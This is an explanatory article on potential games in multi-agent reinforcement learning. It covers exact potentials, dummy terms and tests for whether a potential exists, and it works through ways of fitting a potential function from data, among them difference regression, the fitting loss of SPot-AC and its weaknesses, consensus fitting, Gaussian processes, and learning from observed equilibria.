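# Learning a potential function as a shared objective for independent agents

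## What is a potential function, and why does it give independent learners a common objective?

In game theory, a potential function is a single function of all players' strategies. When one player switches strategy and the others don't, the function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. A game that has such a function is called a potential game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in a 1996 paper, *Potential Games*. Robert Rosenthal had already found a large family of examples in 1973, called congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources such as roads, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it.

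The idea has since spread to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs ("agents") share an environment and each learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. When the agents have different rewards, training can cycle or otherwise fail to settle. Existing convergence guarantees mostly cover special cases, such as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and teams with a single reward (*NePPO*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026). Some games with separate rewards resemble the team case because they have a potential function, which rises whenever an agent improves its own reward. Some methods therefore estimate that function from data and use it as a common reward for all the agents. *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials* (Mguni, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presented one such method, SPot-AC.

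### Deviations and the exact potential

A one-shot game consists of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A joint strategy $a=(a_i,a_{-i})$ lists one strategy per player, where $a_i$ is player $i$'s strategy and $a_{-i}$ collects everyone else's. The payoff to player $i$ is $u_i(a)$. A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all others keep theirs. A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by a unilateral deviation, and an approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than some stated amount $\epsilon$ by one.

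One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs are (2,2) at CC, (0,3) at CD, (3,0) at DC and (1,1) at DD, with player 1's choice and payoff listed first. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so DD is the only Nash equilibrium.

An exact potential is a function $\Phi$ of the joint strategy such that, for every player $i$, every pair of strategies $a_i,a_i'$ and every choice $a_{-i}$ by the others,

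$$\Phi(a_i',a_{-i})-\Phi(a_i,a_{-i})=u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

This is Monderer and Shapley's condition, as stated in *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (Chen and Maheshwari, 2026). The same $\Phi$ has to work for all players. The equation constrains only unilateral deviations, so it places no direct condition on how payoffs change when two players move together. An ordinal potential satisfies a weaker condition, since its change need only have the same sign as the deviating player's change in payoff.

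In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of defectors is an exact potential. There are only four deviations to check, not counting reversals:

- CC to DC: player 1's payoff goes from 2 to 3, and the number of defectors from 0 to 1.
- CD to DD: player 1's payoff goes from 0 to 1, and the number of defectors from 1 to 2.
- CC to CD: player 2's payoff goes from 2 to 3, and the number of defectors from 0 to 1.
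- DC to DD: player 2's payoff goes from 0 to 1, and the number of defectors from 1 to 2.

Both quantities rise by 1 every time. The number of defectors plus 7 would work equally well, but two exact potentials for the same game can differ only by a constant. This is because the definition fixes the change in $\Phi$ whenever one player switches strategy, and any joint strategy can be reached from any other by switching one player at a time.

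### The dummy term

Take the gap between a player's payoff and the potential, $d_i=u_i-\Phi$. When player $i$ alone switches strategy, the definition makes $u_i$ and $\Phi$ change by the same amount, and the gap stays where it was, whatever that player does. It can depend only on the others. So every payoff in a potential game splits into two parts,

$$u_i(a)=\Phi(a)+d_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $d_i$ is the dummy term. In the prisoner's dilemma the dummy term is 2 if the other player cooperates and −1 if the other player defects.

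| Joint strategy | Potential | Player 1: potential + dummy | Player 2: potential + dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| CD | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| DC | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| DD | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The name "dummy" is slightly misleading, because the term can matter a great deal to a player's welfare. When player 2 switches to defection, player 1's dummy term drops by 3, which outweighs the rise of 1 in the potential. The term is called a dummy because player 1 can't change it in a one-shot game, so it never affects player 1's choice.

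In a team game, or identical-interest game, every player receives the same reward. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes a potential game as the sum of an identical-interest game and a "non-strategic" game, which here are the potential and the dummy terms. Removing the dummy terms leaves a team game in which any unilateral deviation changes the deviating player's reward by the same amount as in the original game, so both games have the same Nash equilibria.

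The shared part of the payoffs, the potential, differs from the players' average payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average is 2 at CC, 1.5 at CD and DC, and 1 at DD, so it falls with each defection while the potential rises. Any two-player game can be split into the average payoff plus a zero-sum remainder, but *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) notes that this split can produce a potential game far from the potential game closest to the original, even when the original is itself a potential game. The paper separates the strategic part of a game, which affects incentives, from the non-strategic part, and splitting payoffs into a potential and a dummy term makes the same separation.

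### Testing whether a potential exists

Payoffs can be checked against the requirements of a potential even without a candidate for $\Phi$. The check uses a closed loop of unilateral deviations and records the moving player's payoff change at each step. If a potential exists, each of these changes equals the change in $\Phi$, and they must sum to zero because $\Phi$ returns to its starting value. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loop from CC to DC to DD to CD and back to CC gives +1, +1, −1, −1, which sums to zero.

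Conversely, if every closed loop sums to zero, the game has a potential function. We can construct it by choosing a starting joint strategy, setting $\Phi=0$ there, and defining $\Phi$ at any other joint strategy as the sum of the movers' payoff changes along any path to it. Any two paths to the same joint strategy give the same value, because going out along one and back along the other makes a closed loop. Monderer and Shapley showed that checking loops of four steps, in which two players each move away and then back, is enough. Matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, has only one such loop, and its sum is not zero, so the game has no potential function.

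A two-by-two game has one of these squares, but a game with ten players and ten strategies each has about nine trillion, so checking every square is infeasible in most games that interest machine-learning researchers. Mguni and colleagues point out the same problem with computing $\Phi$ directly from its definition, which requires going through the joint action space.

Smooth games allow a tidier version. Suppose each player picks a number $x_i$ from an interval and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Then an exact potential exists if and only if, for every pair of players,

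$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

This equation is the closed-cycle test on an infinitesimally small square, because the sum around a square with sides $h$ and $k$ is, to leading order, $hk$ times the difference between the two cross-derivatives. It means that player $j$'s strategy shifts player $i$'s marginal incentive exactly as much as $i$'s strategy shifts $j$'s. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) puts the condition in matrix form. Each player's gradient with respect to its own strategy is stacked into one vector, and the game is a potential game when the Jacobian of that vector (its matrix of derivatives) is symmetric.

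The prisoner's dilemma passes trivially, since the gain from defecting doesn't depend on the other player and both cross-derivatives are zero. The Cournot duopoly, which Mguni and colleagues use as an analytic check on their method, is a better illustration. Two firms choose outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the price falls as total output rises, and firm $i$ earns $x_i(\alpha-\beta(x_1+x_2))-\gamma x_i$. Both cross-derivatives equal $-\beta$. The potential is

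$$\Phi=(\alpha-\gamma)(x_1+x_2)-\beta(x_1^2+x_2^2)-\beta x_1x_2,$$

and subtracting it from firm 1's profit leaves $\beta x_2^2-(\alpha-\gamma)x_2$, which involves only firm 2's output, as a dummy term should.

### Why selfish improvement climbs the potential

Suppose the players in a finite potential game move one at a time, each switching strategy only when that strictly raises its own payoff. Each switch raises $\Phi$ by as much as it raises that player's payoff, so play can never return to a joint strategy it has left. Since there are finitely many joint strategies, play must eventually reach one where no player can gain by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this takes two steps from CC. Every finite potential game therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and any joint strategy that maximises $\Phi$ is one.

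That argument depends on players changing their actions one at a time. In a coordination game, suppose both players get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Since their payoffs are identical, the common payoff is the potential. If play starts at AB and both players switch to their best responses simultaneously, they move to BA, then back to AB, and so on forever. If only one of them switches, they coordinate at once. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, point out that taking turns requires central scheduling, which independent learners usually can't arrange.

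Gradient learning gets around this by taking small steps. Differentiate $u_i=\Phi+d_i$ with respect to player $i$'s own strategy. The dummy term doesn't contain that strategy, so it drops out:

$$\nabla_{x_i}u_i=\nabla_{x_i}\Phi.$$

Each player's gradient on its own reward is therefore that player's component of the gradient of $\Phi$. If all players follow these gradients simultaneously with the same step size, the joint update is exactly a gradient step on $\Phi$, even though no one has computed $\Phi$. The step must be small enough that their combined update doesn't overshoot.

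The same applies to discrete choices if the players randomise. Cen and colleagues observe that, because expectations are linear, the potential condition carries over from fixed actions to probabilities of actions. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of defecting. The expected potential is $p+q$, player 1's expected payoff is $p+2-2q$, and the derivative of each with respect to $p$ is 1. Both players therefore move towards defecting with certainty. The potential rises from 0 to 2 while each player's reward falls from 2 to 1, so the potential is not a reliable measure of success.

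*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) writes the identity as an equality between a player's vector of payoffs, one entry per action, and that player's block of the potential's gradient. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, player 1's payoff vector is $(2-2q,\;3-2q)$ and the gradient block is $(q,\;1+q)$, so both entries differ by the expected dummy term, $2-3q$. This difference is harmless because adding the same number to every action's payoff doesn't change how the actions compare. Since the probabilities sum to one, it also shifts the expected payoff of every mixed strategy by the same amount.

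### Games with many steps

Reinforcement learning mostly concerns games that last more than one move. In a stochastic game, the players face a state at each step, such as the positions of several robots, and choose their actions simultaneously. Each player's reward and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state depend on the current state and the joint action. The one-shot game played in a given state is called the stage game.

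A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Player $i$'s value under a joint policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect from a starting state $s$,

$$V_i^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\,\big|\,s_0=s\big],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is its reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Mguni and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$ in their experiments, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A Nash equilibrium is now a joint policy from which no player can raise its value by changing only its own policy.

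An independent learner updates only its own policy and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) uses a strict version: players exchange no policies, gradients or cost functions, need not see one another's actions, and learn only from their own costs. Learning this way is difficult because the surroundings keep changing. A player who keeps cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may see its reward fall from 2 to 0 because the other player has learned to defect. The potential rises during this change, so it is a more coherent record of the pair's behavior than either player's reward curve.

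For the gradient argument to carry over to stochastic games, the players' values must have a potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov potential games, where each player's value is a common potential plus a term that depends only on the others' policies. It shows that when each agent independently runs gradient ascent on its own value, the resulting sequence of policies is the same as under gradient ascent on the potential. A potential in each separate stage game does not guarantee this, because actions also affect later states.

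The standard measure of how far a joint policy is from equilibrium is exploitability, which is how much players could still gain by best responding to the others' current strategies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Mguni and colleagues average the gain over players, whereas the "NE-gap" of Cen and colleagues takes the largest gain. At DC in the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 can gain nothing and player 2 can gain 1, so the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The choice matters more with many agents, because the average can be low even when one agent has a lot to gain. In an exact potential game, each player's gain equals the amount by which its best response would raise $\Phi$.

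### Why learn a function that agents already climb?

Agents that follow their own rewards already increase the potential. With exact gradients and an exact potential, replacing each agent's reward with $\Phi$ produces the same updates, so estimating $\Phi$ helps only if it is used for something other than following its gradient from the agents' current position.

One such use is a shared critic. Many reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a model that predicts long-run reward and guides changes to the policy. Agents with separate rewards each need their own critic, but with a potential they can share one that improves with every agent's experience. Mguni and colleagues list this among the advantages of the distributed form of their method, which uses reward samples from all the agents to estimate one potential. Etesami provides some theoretical support for games whose long-run potential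 is the discounted sum of a state-by-state potential, with estimators of how much each action improves the potential and bounds in which the error from an imperfect potential is added once rather than amplified.

But the shared reward can also be a worse signal. If ten agents never affect one another, each agent's own reward depends only on its own action, while the potential is the sum of all ten rewards. Nine of the ten terms in the shared reward are then unrelated to what a given agent does. SPot-AC avoids much of this problem because its critic takes everybody's actions as input, so an agent can estimate how the prediction changes with its own action while the others stay fixed. However, the agents need information about one another. They observe one another's rewards in the basic version of SPot-AC and exchange estimates of the potential's parameters in the distributed version. Although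 they choose their actions separately, they are therefore not independent learners in Etesami's strict sense.

Once the common reward is known, it can also be used for planning. The game becomes an optimisation problem with a single objective, so standard tools apply. Mguni and colleagues turn the game into a Markov decision process, the single-decision-maker counterpart of a stochastic game, with the potential as its reward. Kalanther and colleagues pass their learned potential to existing algorithms for cooperative agents. Neither approach makes the problem smaller. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint actions in every state, so SPot-AC still gives each agent its own policy instead of searching over joint actions.

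The most interesting reason is probably choice among equilibria. In the coordination game above, AA and BB are both Nash equilibria, with potentials 2 and 1. If the agents start by choosing A less than a third of the time, B gives each of them a higher expected reward, and following their gradients leads them to BB. Someone who has the whole potential function can compare its two peaks and direct the agents to AA. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) reports a related result for agents who weigh a collective benefit against risky private rewards. In that setting, best-response learning may miss the equilibrium with the highest potential, while a method that repeatedly maximises a simpler lower bound on the potential is guaranteed to reach it. The paper adds a regularising term that makes the potential strictly concave. It leaves to future work non-convex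 models, where a function can have several separate peaks, as in the coordination game.

So the search finds the better equilibrium, and a fitted potential only makes that search possible. Agents that run ordinary gradient ascent on a perfectly fitted $\Phi$ from the same bad start in the coordination game will still end up at BB. Kalanther and colleagues also suggest restricting the form of the learned potential so that training favours equilibria the designer prefers. In an exact potential game, the potential is unique up to a constant, and any other function misstates at least one agent's incentives. The designer therefore has this option only when accepting an approximation or requiring the function to be accurate just around the equilibrium that the agents reach.

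## How is a potential function fitted from sampled joint strategies?

The definition of an exact potential works as a regression problem almost as it stands, because it fixes how much $\Phi$ has to change in every unilateral deviation. So the simplest way to fit a potential is to draw a joint action $a$ at random, pick a player $i$ and an alternative action $a_i'$, and record how much $i$'s reward changes when it alone switches. A candidate function $P_\rho$, with adjustable parameters $\rho$, then has to reproduce these changes as closely as possible:

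$$\min_\rho\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\big[P_\rho(a_i',a_{-i})-P_\rho(a_i,a_{-i})\big]-\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is least squares on differences, or difference regression for short. The sum of squared errors includes every player's deviations, because one function has to fit them all.

### Recovering the potential of a Cournot game

Take the Cournot duopoly again, with constants that make firm $i$'s reward $a_i(3-a_1-a_2)$. The price is 3 minus total output, and production costs nothing. The potential is

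$$\Phi=3(a_1+a_2)-a_1^2-a_2^2-a_1a_2,$$

and the only Nash equilibrium is (1,1), where $\Phi$ reaches its maximum of 3.

Suppose we know only that the potential is quadratic, and start from the candidate $P=b_1a_1+b_2a_2+c_1a_1^2+c_2a_2^2+m\,a_1a_2$. Each sampled deviation gives one equation for the coefficients.

| Deviation | Who moves | Mover's reward | Potential | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
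| (0,0) to (1,0) | Firm 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | $b_1+c_1=2$ |
| (0,0) to (2,0) | Firm 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | $2b_1+4c_1=2$ |
| (0,0) to (0,1) | Firm 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | $b_2+c_2=2$ |
| (0,0) to (0,2) | Firm 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | $2b_2+4c_2=2$ |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | Firm 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | $b_2+c_2+m=1$ |
| (1,1) to (2,1) | Firm 1 | 1 to 0 | 3 to 2 | $b_1+3c_1+m=-1$ |

The first two rows give $b_1=3$ and $c_1=-1$, the next two give the same values for firm 2, and the fifth then gives $m=-1$. The sixth row agrees with these values, since $3-3-1=-1$. This checks that the two firms' rewards are consistent, because the sixth row comes from firm 1 and the value of $m$ came from firm 2. If firm 1's reward were $a_1(3-a_1-2a_2)$, the sixth row would require $m=-2$, and no single function could satisfy all six equations. The regression would then leave some error, which is how a failed closed-cycle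 test shows up in sampled data.

The candidate has no constant term because a constant cancels out of every difference. The dummy terms cancel too, which is why the regression uses differences rather than the rewards themselves. At (1,0), the two firms' rewards are 2 and 0, and one function can't equal both. Least squares on the rewards would fit their average, $(a_1+a_2)(3-a_1-a_2)/2$, which peaks at a total output of 1.5, the amount a cartel would produce. If each firm makes 0.75, either can gain by making more, so the peak isn't an equilibrium.

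One can still fit rewards directly by giving each player its own dummy function, which depends only on the other players' actions. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) includes this structure in a larger model of agents' costs, with one neural network for the potential and further networks for the dummy functions. This approach can use each observation by itself, whereas difference regression needs pairs of observations in which only one player's action changes. A simulator can produce such pairs on demand, but in ordinary play everyone moves at once, and with continuous actions two recorded joint actions will almost never differ in only one player's action.

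Whether the fitted potential is unique up to a constant also depends on which deviations the sample contains. If only firm 1 deviates, adding any function of $a_2$ to $P$ leaves the fit unchanged. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* treats joint strategies as points in a graph and links two of them when a unilateral deviation leads from one to the other. The full graph is connected, so there is only one free constant. A sample covers only some of the links, and if these form separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. A neural network will still output values for every piece, but the differences in value between pieces come from its architecture and initialisation rather than from the data.

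### The fitting step in SPot-AC

For continuous actions, the gradient identity $\partial R_i/\partial a_i=\partial\Phi/\partial a_i$ can replace differences, where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $\Phi$ is the potential function. *Stochastic Potential Games* (Mguni, 2020) applied this identity in every state of a stochastic game. For firm 1 in the Cournot game, both sides equal $3-2a_1-a_2$.

Mguni and colleagues combine this equation with random policies, since reinforcement learning agents usually sample their actions. Their procedure runs as follows:

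1. Give each agent a policy $\pi_i$ with parameters $\eta_i$ and very little randomness, for example a normal distribution with mean $\eta_i$ and a small standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Draw policy parameters for all the agents, and a state $s$, at random.
3. Sample actions from the policies and compute a residual for each agent,
$$g^i=\nabla_{\eta_i}\ln\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}+\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\right)\big[R_i-P_\rho\big](s,a).$$
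4. Square the residuals, average them over the agents, and adjust $\rho$ by a gradient step. Then go back to step 2.

The first factor in the residual is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action. For the normal policy it is $(a_i-\eta_i)/\sigma^2$. The second factor measures how far the candidate's slope is from the slope of the agent's reward.

The policies need to be nearly deterministic because the potential condition concerns definite actions. A lemma in the paper bounds the error from using a random policy by a constant times the policy's variance. In the Cournot game, if firm 1 randomises around $\eta_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected reward is exactly $\sigma^2$ lower than if it always produced $\eta_1$, so a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.01. The error is guaranteed to shrink this fast only if the rewards are smooth. At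 a kink, such as that of $|a|$ at zero, it shrinks only in proportion to $\sigma$.

$P_\rho$ can be a neural network that takes the state and all agents' actions as input. Gradient descent on such a network is guaranteed to reach a point where the loss is flat, but the loss may not be zero there. The full algorithm fits the potential during training. The agents act with their current policies and store what happens, and each round updates the potential on a small batch of stored data before updating the critic and the policies. The common reward therefore changes while the agents learn from it, and its accuracy in any region depends on whether they have visited that region.

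The stored data consist of states, joint actions and rewards, but the residual also requires the derivative of the reward. In the paper's analytic check on the Cournot game, this derivative comes from the known profit formula. When the formula is unknown, one could differentiate a model fitted to the rewards, or compare the rewards at two nearby actions. The comparison amplifies noise when the actions are close together. If each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a slope computed from a step of 1 has noise of about 0.14, while a slope computed from a step of 0.01 has noise of about 14. For their routing games, Mguni and colleagues plot the squared gap between the change in the fitted potential and the change in reward during training. This is the loss used in difference regression, so their implementation may be closer to that simple method than the formulas suggest.

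### What a zero loss proves

For a true potential the slopes match everywhere, so the residual is zero for every sampled action and its average is zero too. The paper's Proposition 1 states the condition in this averaged form. The converse fails, and the Cournot game is enough to show it. There is no state, so with the quadratic candidate from above firm 1's residual is

$$g^1=\frac{a_1-\eta_1}{\sigma^2}\Big[(3-b_1)-2(1+c_1)a_1-(1+m)a_2\Big].$$

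Averaging over the sampled actions removes the terms with $b_1$ and $m$, whatever their values, because the score has mean zero and is independent of $a_2$. This leaves $-2(1+c_1)$. Minimizing the square of this average therefore sets $c_1=-1$, and firm 2's residual sets $c_2=-1$, but the linear and cross terms stay undetermined. The function $-a_1^2-a_2^2$ has zero loss even though it peaks at (0,0), where neither firm produces anything. The function $10(a_1+a_2)-a_1^2-a_2^2$ also has zero loss, and it peaks at (5,5), where each firm would lose 35.

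Squaring each sampled residual before averaging avoids this. The expected loss for firm 1 is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[(3-b_1)-2(1+c_1)\eta_1-(1+m)\eta_2\Big]^2+(1+m)^2+12(1+c_1)^2,$$

which is zero only at the correct coefficients. The appendix of Mguni and colleagues permits both versions: one can evaluate the residual at sampled actions, or approximate its expectation by averaging over many samples, and then square. In the second version, more careful averaging makes the fit worse. The square of an average over $K$ samples equals, in expectation, the squared mean plus the variance divided by $K$, and all the information about $b_1$ and $m$ is in the variance. With few samples the method may work reasonably well because the average is inaccurate.

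The paper's Cournot check gets the right potential by matching terms inside the bracket. This requires the bracket to be zero at every action, a condition that minimising the paper's integral does not impose.

The underlying trouble is one derivative too many. The average of the score times a function of the action is already the derivative of that function's expected value with respect to the policy's mean (policy-gradient methods rest on this identity). If the function is itself a derivative, the result is a second derivative, in which linear terms leave no trace. Without the inner derivative, the condition would be

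$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\eta_i}\ln\pi_i(a_i)\,(R_i-P_\rho)(a)\big]=0,$$

which for firm 1 works out as $(3-b_1)-2(1+c_1)\eta_1-(1+m)\eta_2=0$. Imposing it at several choices of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ recovers every coefficient. It also needs only sampled rewards and no slopes. Here the averaging has to come before the squaring, since the zero mean of the score is what removes the dummy term. Squaring each sample would pull $P_\rho$ towards the agents' rewards themselves, dummy terms included.

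The state derivative causes a separate problem. The residual includes it because actions alone determine the potential only up to an arbitrary function of the state. Adding $k(s)$ to $\Phi$ doesn't affect how much $\Phi$ changes when a player deviates within a state, but when actions influence later states, it acts as a bonus for reaching some states and avoiding others. SPot-AC removes this freedom by assuming state transitivity, which means that for a fixed joint action, changing the state changes every player's reward by the same amount. The potential must then change by that amount too. Under this assumption, the action slope and the state slope of $R_i-\Phi$ are each zero, but the residual only tests whether their sum is zero.

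Suppose both Cournot firms also receive a payment $s$, which is the state, so the true potential is $\Phi(a)+s$. Adding $c(a_1+a_2-s)$ to this potential raises its slope in each action by $c$ and lowers its slope in the state by $c$. The sum of the action and state slopes is therefore unchanged for each firm, and the fitting loss stays at zero for every $c$, even if the loss squares each sample's error. With $c=3$, the fitted function peaks at actions $(2,2)$, where the price is −1 and each firm loses 2 on its output.

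When the state $s$ is the level of demand and firm $i$'s reward is $a_i(s-a_1-a_2)$, state transitivity fails, because extra demand is worth more to whichever firm produces more. Every stage game still has the potential $s(a_1+a_2)-a_1^2-a_2^2-a_1a_2$, but this correct function has a positive loss because firm 1's slopes are off by $-a_2$. The function $\tfrac12\big(s^2-(a_1+a_2)^2\big)$ has zero loss, but it isn't a potential for any of the stage games. For non-negative outputs, it peaks where both firms produce nothing, however high the demand.

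Squaring the two slopes separately would fix the first example, and in the second it would correctly leave a positive error for every candidate. It would also avoid adding quantities of different kinds. In the routing games, the state records how much of each agent's commodity is at each node, while an action divides it among edges, so the two gradients generally have different lengths. Without such a change, a low loss is weak evidence about the potential. The paper's guarantee that small errors in the potential do little harm assumes that the learned function is close to the true one everywhere, which a low loss doesn't establish.

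### Fitting with private rewards

According to a footnote in the SPot-AC paper, the agents can also fit the potential without seeing one another's rewards, but this takes more trajectory data. However, an agent that fits a potential to its own rewards alone can simply return its own reward function. For example, firm 1's profit, $3a_1-a_1^2-a_1a_2$, fits firm 1's deviations perfectly. Those deviations determine $b_1$, $c_1$ and $m$, but finding $b_2$ and $c_2$ requires firm 2's deviations, which also determine $m$.

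The consensus variant gives each agent its own copy $\rho^i$ of the parameters and requires all the copies to agree in the end. Between them the two firms then supply all five coefficients, and neither firm's profit function satisfies both. Each agent repeats two updates:

$$\rho^i\leftarrow\sum_j c(i,j)\,\rho^j-\alpha\,\kappa^i,\qquad \kappa^i\leftarrow\sum_j c(i,j)\,\kappa^j+\big(\text{new local gradient}-\text{old local gradient}\big).$$

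The weights $c(i,j)$ determine how much agent $i$ listens to agent $j$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In the first update an agent averages its parameters with those of its neighbours and then takes a step along $\kappa^i$. The second update keeps $\kappa^i$ close to the average of everyone's gradients. It starts as the agent's own gradient, spreads through the averaging, and picks up each agent's latest change along the way. If the weights into and out of every agent sum to one, the $\kappa$'s always add up to the sum of the current local gradients. So all the agents end up descending the same total loss, though none of them has seen another's rewards. (The paper prints the gradient of $g^i$ in these updates. To minimise the stated objective it has to be the gradient of the square.)

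Each agent's reward stays private, but the agent still observes the state and the whole joint action. The agents also exchange two vectors as long as the parameter list in every round, which can be a lot of traffic for a neural network. Chen and Maheshwari also assume that each player knows only its own utility, but they minimise the largest error over all deviations instead of the average squared error, which suits games that have no exact potential.

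How quickly fitting gets harder as agents are added depends mostly on how much structure the candidate function assumes. A quadratic potential for $N$ Cournot firms has $N$ linear terms, $N$ squares and one product for each pair of firms, or 44 coefficients for eight firms. The formula in the SPot-AC appendix for more than two firms contains only the pairs that involve firm $i$, so it changes from firm to firm, whereas a single potential needs every pair once. For a neural network, the number of inputs grows in proportion to $N$, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all the agents. Covering the joint action space with samples is harder. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the potential over the joint space of policy parameters takes more and more computation, and they propose the consensus variant to address this. It divides the computation among the agents, but a potential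 in which every agent interacts with every other in complicated ways would still take many samples to learn.

### Least squares on the full payoff table

Sampling is unnecessary when the game has finitely many actions and known payoffs. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* computes the potential whose changes over all unilateral deviations are closest, in total squared error, to the deviating players' payoff changes. This projects the game's payoff changes onto the set of changes that some potential could produce.

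The solution satisfies one linear equation for each joint strategy. The differences between the potential at that joint strategy and at every joint strategy one deviation away must add up to the same total as the corresponding differences in the deviating players' payoffs. If the two Cournot firms can choose only outputs of 0, 1 or 2, the potential is 3 at (1,1) and 2 at each of its four neighbours, so the differences in potential total 4. Each firm earns 1 at (1,1) and would earn 0 at either of its other outputs, so the payoff differences also total 4. Solving all nine equations together recovers the potential up to a constant. The paper's closed-form solution sets the constant so that the potential averages zero over the nine joint strategies, which here means subtracting 5/3 from $\Phi$.

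Difference regression computes this projection by sampling, provided that the samples weight every deviation equally and the candidate function is flexible enough to represent the whole table. The weights affect the result unless the game is an exact potential game, where the correct function has no error on any deviation. In other games, a regression on data from trained agents will give more weight to deviations near the agents' usual behaviour.

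The projection can't fail in the way SPot-AC's loss can, and it has no learning rate to tune or local optimum to get stuck in. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) still uses it to separate a game's potential part from the rest. But the projection needs every player's payoff at every joint strategy, and the number of unknowns is one less than the product of the players' action counts. Eight agents with five actions each would need 390,624 unknowns and 6.25 million comparisons for a single stage game. Each extra agent multiplies the number of unknowns by about five.

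### Gaussian processes for expensive payoffs

When payoffs are hard to observe, the aim is to learn the potential from as few observations as possible. Aprem and Roberts (2018), in *A Bayesian optimization approach to compute the Nash equilibria of potential games*, model the potential as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A covariance function makes nearby points likely to have similar values. Observations narrow the distribution around them, and it stays wide where there are none.

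The potential is never observed, so Aprem and Roberts have the players move one at a time and record the mover's payoff before and after. The difference is a noisy measurement of the change in $\Phi$, with twice the noise variance of a single payoff. Differences of jointly normal variables are also normal, so the standard formulas for updating the distribution still apply. For continuous actions, the payoff change is the integral of the potential's slope along the line from the old action to the new one, and the method estimates the slope from these integrals.

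The algorithm also uses the fitted distribution to choose which joint action to observe next. In the finite version, it considers every joint action that changes one player's action and moves to the one with the largest expected improvement, counting declines as zero. This favours joint actions with high predicted values and those whose values are uncertain. The continuous version estimates a gradient and a suitable step for each player, then moves the player with the most to gain.

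The test was a two-firm Cournot game with curved cost functions, which rule out a simple analytic solution. On a grid of 31 by 31 outputs, and after 11 initial measurements, the method found the equilibrium in two or three iterations, compared with four or five for a Gaussian-process method for general games and 200 for a fully distributed learning rule. With continuous outputs, the method averaged 12 iterations over ten starting points, against nine for a standard optimiser that knew the potential.

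These savings depend on a coordinator who decides which player deviates next and sees the resulting payoff. The motivating case is a cloud-computing operator that can measure its clients' realised utilities, although the clients won't disclose their utility functions. This setting is very different from one in which independent learners explore simultaneously. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations, although sparse approximations reduce this. More players add dimensions to the function, and Aprem and Roberts warn that the numerical integrals in the continuous version may also become expensive to compute. The method learns the potential mainly along its path to an equilibrium, which is enough to find one, but it estimates the rest of the function too poorly to compare peaks well.

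### Learning from equilibria alone

Garg and Jaakkola (2016), in *Learning Tree Structured Potential Games*, fit a potential function to observed joint actions, such as the votes of a group of judges, without using payoffs. They assume that these joint actions are equilibria. No unilateral deviation from an equilibrium can raise the potential, so they look for a function that scores each observed joint action higher, by some margin, than every joint action that differs in only one player's action. The function is a sum of terms for single players and pairs of players, where the pairs form a tree (a network with no loops).

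Even with this restriction, deciding whether a suitable tree and parameters exist is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Garg and Jaakkola let each player choose its preferred neighbours, use a spanning-tree algorithm to reconcile the choices, and then fit the parameters on the resulting tree. The exhaustive version tries every possible set of neighbours for each player, which means 64 sets per player for a dataset of seven Supreme Court justices but over 500 million for one of 30 senators. For the senators, they used an approximation that changes one neighbour at a time and isn't guaranteed to find the best tree. Its running time grows with the square of the number of players times the number of iterations.

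The method recovered the exact tree in a synthetic game with six players and 78 observed equilibria. The Supreme Court tree matched the justices' known ideologies, and the Senate tree placed no Democrat between two Republicans, or vice versa. These results are sensible as descriptions of who interacts with whom, but they are much weaker evidence of the size of anyone's incentives. The paper describes all its results as qualitative.

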